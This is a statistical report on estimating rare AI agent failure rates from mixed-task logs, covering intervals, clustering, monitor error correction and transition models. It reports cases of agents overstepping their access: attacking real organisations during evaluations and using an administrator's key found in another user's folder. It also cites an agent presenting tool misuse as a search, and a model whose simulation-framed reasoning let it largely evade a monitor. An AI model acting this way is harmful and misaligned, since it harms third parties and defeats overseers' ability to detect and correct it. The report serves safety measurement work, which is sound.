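# Estimating rare failure rates of AI agents from logs with mixed tasks

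## The failure rate in question and what agent logs contain

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to work through a task in many steps with little human help. Companies that deploy agents and institutes that test them keep logs of what the agents do. Some logged events are harmful and very rare, such as an agent deleting a database that nobody asked it to touch or bypassing an access control. Estimating a rare failure rate means working out from the logs how often such an event happens per attempt, usually to predict how often it will happen when the agent runs on a larger scale.

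Much of what statisticians know about rare events carries over to agents doing a single kind of task. But agent logs mix many kinds of task, the failure rate can differ a hundredfold between tasks, and the mix in the logs is often not the mix that the agent will face next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found six in which a model attacked systems outside the test and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single test scenario, so the rate could easily have been higher or lower with a different selection of scenarios.

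### Runs, steps and states

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and the log stores it as a sequence of steps. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a step as the model observing the current situation, reasoning, and taking an action that shapes what it observes next. The invented log below comes from a run whose task was to restart a reporting service on a company server.

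| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the service's configuration file | The file's text | Working |
| 2 | Sends the restart command | "Permission denied" | Access denied |
| 3 | Logs in with an administrator's key that it found in another user's folder | A session with full rights | Unauthorised action |
| 4 | Restarts the service and reports success | Confirmation | (not used) |

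The first three columns are the raw log. An analyst adds the fourth, the state, which is a label for the agent's situation at a step. A state is much coarser than the situation it describes. For example, "access denied" applies whatever the server, the error message or the agent's earlier actions. A failure state is a state that counts as the failure of interest, here "unauthorised action". For estimation, the run ends at the failure state, so step 4 has no label.

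The agent in this log finished its task, but the run still counts as failed. In research on agents, a failed run is usually one in which the agent did not do what the user asked, and Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use the term that way in *AgentRx*. They collected 170 failed runs and, for each one, marked by hand the critical step where it went wrong and the category of failure. Raw logs rarely have a field that marks this step.

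### What the logs record

Evaluation logs are the most convenient kind to work with. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that a transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. In one study, the institute collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents based on nine models working on 71 hacking challenges, an average of ten attempts per model on each challenge.

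The institute's evaluation software, Inspect, records the task in every log. Inspect's *Log Files* lists the task and the model among the top-level fields, with the input, output and score of each "sample" (here called a run) below them. *Log Dataframes* explains how to convert logs into tables with one row per evaluation, per sample, or per message or event, linked by identifiers. One field identifies the item in the task's dataset and another gives the repetition number, so an analyst can distinguish ten attempts at one problem from one attempt at each of ten problems. Other fields record errors and limits that cut a sample short.

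Logs from deployment can lack nearly all of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 individual tool calls from the company's public API, which customers' software uses to call its models, because there was no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. The study could follow whole sessions for Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. Part of the trouble is that the customer's software often holds the information about which requests belong together, and the model provider does not. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used standard for recording what software does, call for developers to record a conversation identifier when they have one readily available. Without such an identifier, the logged steps can't be reliably grouped into runs.

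Sampling by step also changes the apparent task mix, or the share of each kind of task. Anthropic notes that its own sample overrepresents deployments that make many tool calls in a row. Suppose nine runs in ten are coding runs with ten tool calls each, and the tenth is a system administration run with forty. System administration then makes up 10% of runs but 31% of tool calls. Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls therefore does not give the share of runs that were software engineering.

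### A running example with two tasks

This report uses one invented example throughout, with known true rates. An agent does two kinds of work, routine coding (task A) and system administration (task B). Runs of both tasks can pass through the state "access denied", which makes it a shared state. From there, a run either ends safely or moves to the failure state because the agent takes an unauthorised action. Runs that never reach "access denied" all end safely.

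| | Task A: routine coding | Task B: system administration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in the log | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of reaching "access denied" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of failing from there | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| True failure rate per run | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Expected failures in a log of 10,000 runs | 0.9 | 10 |

The fourth row is the product of the second and third. Task B fails a hundred times as often as task A because its runs meet refusals five times as often and a refusal is twenty times as likely to lead to failure, perhaps because system administration more often puts a powerful credential within the agent's reach. The numbers are made up, but the shared state is ordinary. Anthropic found that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped work on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access.

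### Which failure rate?

"The failure rate" can mean at least five quantities in this example. F denotes the event that a run ever reaches the failure state.

The simplest failure rate is the rate for one task, P(F given A) = 0.0001 or P(F given B) = 0.01. Even this is an average, since "routine coding" covers many different requests. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study the probability of failure for one fixed input, where all the randomness comes from the model's output. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write f\*(x) for the chance of failure from one starting condition x, and p for its average over the starting conditions that the environment produces.

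Averaging over the tasks in the log gives the rate in the logged mix:

P(F) = 0.9 × P(F given A) + 0.1 × P(F given B) = 0.00009 + 0.001 = 0.00109

This describes the past. Someone who has to decide about next month's deployment needs the rate in the target mix, the task mix for which the failure rate is wanted. The sum is the same with other weights. If next month's runs are half coding and half system administration, it comes to 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00505, nearly five times the logged rate, although the agent is no worse at anything. (The calculation assumes that the rate within each task stays put, which a new tool or a new kind of user could upset.)

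Williams, Sheahan and colleagues make this distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations from an old model's deployment at OpenAI, have a new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. In their notation, they label the resulting rate with both the model that writes the reply and the deployment that supplied the conversations. They use a separate symbol for the new model's rate once people are using it.

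A fourth quantity is the probability that a run fails after reaching a given state. For the state "access denied", it is P(F given access denied, A) = 0.001 for coding and P(F given access denied, B) = 0.02 for system administration. A monitoring system needs this probability when it has just detected a refusal and must decide whether to call a human. If the task is left out of the condition, the probability also depends on what share of the runs in that state came from each task.

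The last quantity has a time limit. Let τ be the step at which a run first enters the failure state, with τ infinite if it never does. Then P(τ ≤ 50) is the chance of failure within fifty steps. This probability never decreases as the limit rises, and it approaches P(F). The difference between P(τ ≤ 50) and P(F) matters whenever the log contains runs that a limit cut short, because a run stopped at step 50 is evidence only about its first fifty steps.

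Published figures also differ in their unit. OpenAI's summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives rates per 100,000 messages. Converting these to rates per run requires knowing how many messages a run contains and whether failures cluster in the same runs. All rates below are per run unless stated otherwise.

### Relative error, and what small rates become at scale

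The standard error of an estimate measures how much the estimate would typically vary between logs of the same size. For rare failures, it needs to be compared with the true rate. Relative error does this by dividing the standard error by the true rate. If the true rate is 0.01 for task B and 0.0001 for task A, a standard error of 0.001 gives a relative error of 10% for B, which is quite good, and 1,000% for A, which makes the estimate worthless.

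When failures are rare, a forecast can be badly wrong and still have a small absolute error. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, which is only about 0.03 percentage points higher but about 21 times the forecast. They write that multiplicative errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

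Researchers in this area often report the factor itself. In OpenAI's example, if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of 1.5 times means an estimate of either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. Uesato and colleagues similarly require in advance that the estimate lie between p/ρ and pρ with a stated probability, where p is the true rate and ρ is the largest factor the analyst will tolerate. When a log contains no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too small by an infinite factor. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count and one to the number of observations before they compare rates.

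According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a failure probability of one in 100,000 with a 10% relative error takes around ten million independent samples.

Estimating the rate is worth the effort because the expected number of failures is the rate times the number of runs. A million runs in the logged mix would produce about 1,090 failures, and a million in the half-and-half mix about 5,050. If the estimated rate is off by some factor, the expected count is off by the same factor. Yang and colleagues give an extreme case, in which perhaps more than a billion users run agents continuously and even a failure with a probability of one in a billion could happen many times.

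When even one failure is too many, the relevant number is the chance of at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, and the outputs are independent, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For the 9,000 coding runs in a log of 10,000, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, it is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. So roughly two such logs in five would contain no coding failures, and an analyst who looked at one of them could easily conclude that coding was safe.

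Jones and colleagues also observe that much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. In the running example, system administration likewise makes up a tenth of the runs but produces about 92% of the expected failures, so the total failure rate depends heavily on how many such runs there are.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

The direct average is the number of failed runs divided by the total number of runs. Uesato and colleagues call it vanilla Monte Carlo, and most people would use it by default. In the running example, the analyst counts the runs that reached an unauthorised action and divides by 10,000. The method needs complete runs and a correct verdict on each. It doesn't need states because it uses only the outcome of each run, so a run that met a refusal and backed off counts the same as one that never came near a refusal.

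Unlike the first method, the second uses what happened during each run. It relies on a transition model, a table of estimated probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The analyst counts how often runs in the log go from "working" to "access denied", from "access denied" to "unauthorised action", and so on, turns the counts into proportions, and uses them to compute the chance of ever reaching failure. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The chance of eventual failure from any point in an output is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how likely that token is. At the start of the output, this chance equals the failure rate. The full calculation is infeasible for tokens because even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of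 ten tokens. It is easy with only a handful of states. However, the analyst must then treat all runs in the same state as if they had the same prospects, and in the running example, the coding runs and system administration runs that reach "access denied" have different prospects.

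## Averaging outcomes over whole runs

With k failures in n runs, the direct average is p̂ = k/n. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, this estimate is unbiased (its expected value is p) and has variance p(1 − p)/n.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Dividing it by p gives the relative error, e, and rearranging gives the number of runs needed for a chosen relative error:

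e = √((1 − p)/(pn)), so n = (1 − p)/(p e²)

For a failure rate p of 0.0001 and a relative error e of 0.3, the required number of runs n is 0.9999/(0.0001 × 0.09), or about 111,000. A relative error of 0.1 requires nine times as many runs, about a million.

For a rare failure, 1 − p is almost 1, so e is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. The precision of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures the log contains. About eleven failures give a relative error of 30% and a hundred give 10%, however many runs it takes to collect them. The formula gives the following results for the running example.

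| | Runs in the log | Expected failures | Relative error | Runs needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: routine coding | 9,000 | 0.9 | 105% | 111,100 |
| Task B: system administration | 1,000 | 10 | 31% | 1,100 |
| Whole log | 10,000 | 10.9 | 30% | 10,200 |

The whole log is almost exactly large enough for a relative error of 30%, but only because system administration supplies nearly all of the failures. The same log is useless for the coding rate on its own. (The whole-log figure is also a figure for the logged mix, and a different target mix calls for the reweighting described later.)

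### Intervals when failures are few

An estimate from a handful of failures needs an interval around it. The textbook 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate follows a symmetric bell curve around the true rate. This normal approximation is poor for 9,000 coding runs with 0.9 expected failures. The failure count cannot go below zero, so its distribution is lopsided. About 41% of such logs contain no failures, 37% contain one, and the rest contain more.

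The analyst also has to estimate the standard error from p̂, because the true p is unknown, so when p̂ is too low, the estimated standard error is too low as well. If the log contains no failures, the normal interval runs from zero to zero. Across all possible logs of 9,000 coding runs, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 59% of the time.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve to find which true rates are compatible with the count. For one failure in 9,000 runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 62 per 100,000, the rate at which only 2.5% of logs of that size would contain one failure or fewer. The lower end is about 0.28 per 100,000, the rate at which only 2.5% would contain one failure or more. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that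 rate is, and often more, so it tends to be a little wide.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the log. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b because it is easy to update. After k failures in n runs, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its middle 95% is the interval. With a = b = ½, known as the Jeffreys prior, the average of the updated distribution is (k + ½)/(n + 1). Williams and colleagues make the same half-failure adjustment before comparing rates.

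The table shows all three intervals, in failures per 100,000 runs.

| Log | Normal | Exact binomial | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 9,000 coding runs | 0 to 0 | 0 to 41 | 0 to 28 |
| 1 failure in 9,000 coding runs | −11 to 33 | 0.28 to 62 | 1.2 to 52 |
| 11 failures in all 10,000 runs | 45 to 175 | 55 to 197 | 58 to 190 |

With eleven failures, the methods roughly agree, though the normal interval is still too low. With one failure or none, the choice of prior noticeably changes the Bayesian interval. An analyst with good evidence from an earlier version of the agent could use a more informative prior to get a narrower interval, but the result would then depend on how similar the two versions are, which the log has too few failures to check.

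### After zero failures

Many logs contain no failures of the kind that matters most. In that case, the upper limit on the failure rate is simple to calculate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3/n approximation is called the "rule of three". After 9,000 clean coding runs, the limit is about 33 per 100,000, more than three times the true rate.

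The constant 3 in the rule of three is for a one-sided 95% limit. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating from a sample how many records match a criterion, uses a 90% limit, for which the constant is 2.3. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% exact interval, the constant is 3.7, which gives the 41 in the table. A Bayesian 95% limit is almost exactly 3/n with a uniform prior but about 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior alone can therefore lower the limit by more than a third for the same failure-free log, so anyone reporting such a limit should also report how they calculated it.

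Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how weak the evidence from a failure-free test is when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.0001, a test of 2,100 independent trials, the size of the largest of the paper's eight evaluation suites, has an 81% chance of showing no failures. With 10,000 trials the chance is 37%, and it falls below 5% only at 29,956 trials.

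Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with that from a single failure. Suppose an agent's failure rate is either 0.0001 or half that. A clean result on 520 trials changes the odds between the two rates by less than 3%, whereas one failure in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. Enough clean trials can distinguish the two rates, but it would take about 46,000 to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

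Experimenters can also mistake a small sample for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studies how models respond when their tools fail at random. Its first analysis found no tool failures in the 90 experimental cells with the three lowest failure rates. The tools were working as designed, but there were too few trials for a failure to come up. On a graph, this looks identical to an effect that has really vanished. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by checking the number of failures behind each point.

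These limits also hold only if the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team decides that 29,956 clean runs in a row will show that the failure rate is below 0.0001, and restarts the count after every failure. If it keeps going, it will eventually get that streak even if the true rate is well above 0.0001. The same problem arises when an analyst checks a deployment log every week and announces a limit once it looks low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits that stay valid no matter when the tester chooses to stop. Its limits apply to a somewhat different quantity, the chance of encountering a category of failure that has not come up before, and the paper tries them on logs of agent sessions with 538 failure categories.

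### Runs that are not independent

So far, n has meant the number of independent runs, but the runs in a log are seldom all independent. Evaluators run an agent many times on the same scenario, and users repeatedly send the same kind of request. If something about a scenario makes failure likely, it affects every run of that scenario.

Suppose one scenario in a hundred has a failure rate of 1% and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 0.01%. If an evaluator draws a new scenario for each of 30,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%, as the rule of three implies. If the evaluator instead draws thirty scenarios and runs each a thousand times, that chance is about 74%, because the thirty usually don't include a scenario that can fail. A log with no failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety in the second case, even though the number of runs is the same.

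Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of m runs each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, defined in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. In the thirty-scenario example, ρ is only about 0.01, but with a thousand runs per scenario the design effect is about 11, so the 30,000 runs are worth roughly 2,750.

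Real model outputs show effects of similar size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, about twenty per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions could make standard errors up to three times as large. It recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. These match the ordinary formula if the runs within each cluster are unrelated, and count each cluster as one observation if its runs always agree.

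Rare failures make these corrections hard to use. Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about fifty. A log with three failures has failures in at most three clusters, so the estimated correlation is mostly noise. A log with no failures contains no information about ρ, so the analyst must get it from another source.

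Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial interval, because that interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the interval for the actual counts alongside a second interval from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, in which each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. The choice of model can change the results considerably. With the same average rate and the same ρ as in the thirty-scenario example, a beta-binomial gives a 49% chance of no failures instead of 74%, because it spreads the risk over more scenarios.

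Published results often leave out the information a reader would need to do this. One of Kaur's examples is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to them, but a reader can't calculate it from the count of prompts.

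*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of challenges, each attempted up to 30 times. The Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Using any of these numbers as n in the rule of three would bound the wrong quantity. A "0%" reported alone is worse, since it could be rounded.

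### Six runs or three incidents?

Anthropic's July 2026 review is a real example of clustering. The six affected runs, out of 141,006, belong to three incidents. Four of the runs come from a single hacking exercise, whose fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. In all four, the model failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it.

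Counting runs gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000 (exact 95% interval 1.6 to 9.3), while counting incidents gives 2.1 per 100,000 (0.44 to 6.2). The second interval is wider in relative terms, with an upper end fourteen times its lower end, compared with six times for the first. It also better reflects how much independent evidence there is, since one unlucky company name caused four of the six failures. Those four runs may also have affected one another. Anthropic writes in its later report that the model found user accounts in the real company's system that other AI instances had probably left there.

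Incidents per 100,000 runs is still an odd unit, because the numerator counts clusters and the denominator counts runs. A proper per-cluster rate would divide the number of scenarios with an incident by the number of scenarios tested.

The intervals account only for chance variation under the conditions of these runs, so neither describes a general failure rate of Claude models. Each of the three incidents involved a different model, and Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. In the exercises, the models were instructed to break into a system. They were told in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models were off. Changing any of these conditions would change the rate, perhaps to zero. Nobody chose this mixture of conditions, and it is unlikely to come up again.

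The count was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that the July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, a single run from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents.

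Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006. This difference comes almost entirely from which transcripts were counted, rather than from how the agents behaved. The larger denominator includes a great many transcripts in which this kind of failure could hardly have happened. It also includes the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of its task), so one run can account for several transcripts. Adding enough irrelevant runs can make a failure rate as small as anyone likes,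 so the rate means little without a description of the runs behind it.

### When a monitor supplies the labels

All the formulas above assume we know which runs failed. Nobody reads all the runs when there are a million of them, so the labels usually come from a monitor, typically another language model that reads each run and flags the ones it classes as failures. Monitors miss some failures and flag some safe runs. When failures are rare, the wrongly flagged safe runs cause most of the error in the estimated failure rate.

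Take a million coding runs from the running example, of which 100 are failures. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe runs, which sounds excellent. It catches 90 failures. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe runs. Only 90 of its 1,090 flags are right, about 8%, and someone who took the flags at face value would put the failure rate at 0.00109 instead of 0.0001. (That this equals the true rate of the whole log in the running example is a coincidence.)

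The same monitor works well for system administration, where the true rate is 0.01. About 90% of its flags there are right, and the share of runs it flags is 0.00999, almost exactly the true rate. For coding, the share it flags is eleven times the true rate. The hundredfold difference between the tasks' true rates therefore shrinks to about ninefold in the flagged shares.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same effect at Pinterest, where a language model labels images and videos that may break the site's rules. Let q be the share of runs flagged, s the share of failures that the monitor catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate). Then

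q = s p + f(1 − p), which rearranges to p = (q − f)/(s − f)

The second form is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. In the coding example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.0001, the correct rate.

For common failures, the correction is easy to apply. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of add-ons. In a hand-checked set of 200, the classifier caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and cleared 94.2% of the sound ones. The correction raised the estimate only to 26.5%.

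For rare failures, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f causes a large error in the corrected rate. If the analyst believes f is 0.0009 when it is really 0.001, the corrected coding rate is 0.00021, twice the true rate. If the analyst believes f is 0.0011, the corrected rate is negative. Even with everything else known perfectly, estimating f well enough to get the corrected rate within a relative error of 30% would take about 1.4 million hand-labelled safe runs. That is twelve times the 111,000 correctly labelled runs needed to estimate the rate directly to the same precision, without a monitor.

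Sensitivity is hard to estimate because there are so few known failures to test the monitor on. Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for its catch rate. Even that range is too optimistic if there are incidents that no search has found. A monitor that catches every known failure may still have a sensitivity below 1. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by giving the flagged share, the sensitivity and the false positive rate a Jeffreys prior each, and computing the corrected rate for 200,000 random draws from the three updated distributions.

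A monitor's sensitivity may also vary with the kind of failure. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitor flagged about half of the actions in the attack by Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1% in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, apparently because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A sensitivity measured on the first kind of failure would be far too high for the second. Applying the same monitor to a run several times helps little, because its verdicts are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to these repeated verdicts as one would to repeated runs.

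No correction is possible when the monitor cannot detect a failure, because q is then zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the scores from the language model that judged quality. In a larger set of 220 conversations, that model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes reached the gate. Only people reading unflagged conversations could have discovered the problem.

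### Auditing both flagged and unflagged runs

A sounder approach is to use the monitor only to sort the runs into two groups and have people read a random sample from each. If the monitor flags N₁ runs and leaves N₀ unflagged, and the audits find failure rates of p̂₁ and p̂₀ in the two groups, the estimate for the whole log is

p̂ = (N₁ p̂₁ + N₀ p̂₀)/(N₁ + N₀)

This does not require s or f. The auditors measure the monitor's errors in this log, so they do not have to assume that its error rates from another dataset apply here.

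The failure rate in the flagged group is easy to estimate because failures are common there. In the coding example, reading all 1,090 flagged runs finds the 90 failures, and a sample of a few hundred would give a decent estimate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant people, similarly corrects for classifier error only among reports that a first search picked out, where 78% are true cases. It treats the corrected count as meaningless in the full set, where about one report in a thousand is a true case. But a correction within the flagged group cannot recover cases that the first search missed.

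The uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs. Suppose auditors read 5,000 of the roughly one million unflagged coding runs and find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would mean about 600 missed failures, though the true number in this example is ten. Adding the 90 failures found among the flagged runs gives a range of 90 to about 690 for the total.

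A random sample of the same size, 6,090 runs, drawn without a monitor would probably have contained no failures, giving an upper limit of about 490. The monitor usefully raised the lower limit from zero to 90 but did not lower the upper limit. The auditors would have to read about 33,000 unflagged runs and find no failures to reduce the limit on missed failures to 90, the number the monitor caught.

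Each audited run stands for 200 unflagged ones, so finding one failure among the 5,000 adds 200 to the estimated total. In this example, that happens in about 5% of audits. In the other 95%, the auditors find nothing and estimate that the monitor missed nothing. The estimates average to the correct figure of ten missed failures over many audits, but no single audit can produce that figure. The interval matters much more than the estimate here, and it should not come from a bootstrap, because resampling 5,000 clean runs can never produce a failure.

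When the audit contains failures, a bootstrap is a convenient way to combine several sources of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole clusters, which are scientific papers with all their reviews. It also redraws the classifier's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it correctly leaves unflagged) at the same time, so the interval reflects both clustering and labelling error.

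Auditors can also use a risk score to choose which unflagged runs to read, rather than giving every run the same chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection that rises with its risk score, then weight each selected item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with ten times the chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. They add a small constant to the score to keep every item's chance above zero. This finds more failures per hour of reading if the score predicts failure well. If selection depends too heavily on the score, a single failure with a low score can dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues use the same sampling method to check the labelling model, since error rates from a convenient set of examples may not apply to the items that count most.

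Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. Only the first scan checked the other 472 million or so. Sampling these would do little to rule out missed failures, because finding none in 5,000 transcripts would still be consistent with about 283,000 failures in the remainder. The reason to trust the first scan is that an agent attacking a system over the internet has to contact an address, which normally appears in the transcript. Many other failures, such as an agent using a credential it was not meant to have, leave no such trace.

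## Estimating the rate from step-to-step transitions

A log of 10,000 runs can easily contain 100,000 moves from one state to the next. A transition model uses all of these moves, while the direct average uses only the 10,000 outcomes. Both methods still give exactly the same estimate of the overall failure rate when the log consists of complete runs. The transition model is more precise, sometimes far more, for certain other estimates, such as the failure rate of a task with few runs.

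### From counts to a failure rate

A transition model makes the Markov assumption that a run's next move depends only on its current state, not on its task or earlier steps. This assumption is often wrong for agents, but most of this section relies on it. Later sections cover how to test it and what happens when it fails.

In one log from the running example, 1,400 of the 10,000 runs met a refusal and eleven failed. Suppose every run starts in the state "working" and runs spend ten steps there on average. A run ends either in the failure state, "unauthorised action", or in "safe end", which covers every other ending. The analyst counts how often runs move from each state to every other state.

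| From | To "working" | To "access denied" | To "unauthorised action" | To "safe end" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 90,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 8,600 | 100,000 |
| Access denied | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1,389 | 1,400 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the estimated transition probabilities. The probabilities of moving between non-final states go into a matrix Q, whose rows are (0.9, 0.014) for "working" and (0, 0) for "access denied". The probabilities of moving directly to failure go into a vector R, which is (0, 0.00786).

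Let u(i) be the chance that a run in state i ever reaches failure. On its next move, the run may fail, with probability R(i). It may instead move to a non-final state j, with probability Q(i,j), and then its chance of failing is u(j). If it ends safely, it adds nothing. So

u(i) = R(i) + Σⱼ Q(i,j) u(j), or in matrix form u = R + Qu

Rearranging gives the solution, where I is the identity matrix:

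u = (I − Q)⁻¹R

This is easy to do by hand with two states. The value of u from "access denied" is 11/1,400, or 0.00786. The value from "working" satisfies u = 0.9u + 0.014 × 0.00786, which gives u = 0.0011. If runs can start in several states, the overall failure rate is the average of u over those states, weighted by the share of runs that start in each.

Each entry of the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ is an expected number of visits to a state. The row for "working" is (10, 0.14), so an average run visits "working" ten times and "access denied" 0.14 times. The failure rate is the sum, over both states, of the expected visits multiplied by the chance of failing on the next move.

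The solution also equals the sum R + QR + Q²R + …, whose terms are the chances of failing on the first move, the second move, and so on. The first 49 terms add up to P(τ ≤ 50), the chance of failure within fifty steps, because a run makes 49 moves between its first step and its fiftieth. In this log, that chance is 0.00109, slightly less than the 0.0011 for runs of any length.

The equations have no unique solution if the log contains a state that runs entered but never left, for instance because a step limit stopped every run there. The log then contains no data on what happens after that state.

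### The same calculation in reinforcement learning and chemistry

Researchers have studied this estimator for decades in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from that state onwards. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the failure state, the value of a state is the chance of failure from that state.

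Temporal difference (TD) learning estimates the value of each state by making it agree with the average estimate for the states that follow it. The simplest version adjusts the estimate a little after every step. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) instead solves for all the states at once. When each state has its own entry in a table, LSTD is exactly the formula u = (I − Q)⁻¹R. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009) shows that this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses the transition probabilities that make the logged runs most likely.

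*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) applies LSTD to rare events, such as a self-driving car crashing. Cheng and Weare note that the step-by-step version of TD converges very slowly when the event typically takes a long time to happen. An analyst with only a few states has no reason to use the step-by-step version, since solving the equations directly takes a fraction of a second.

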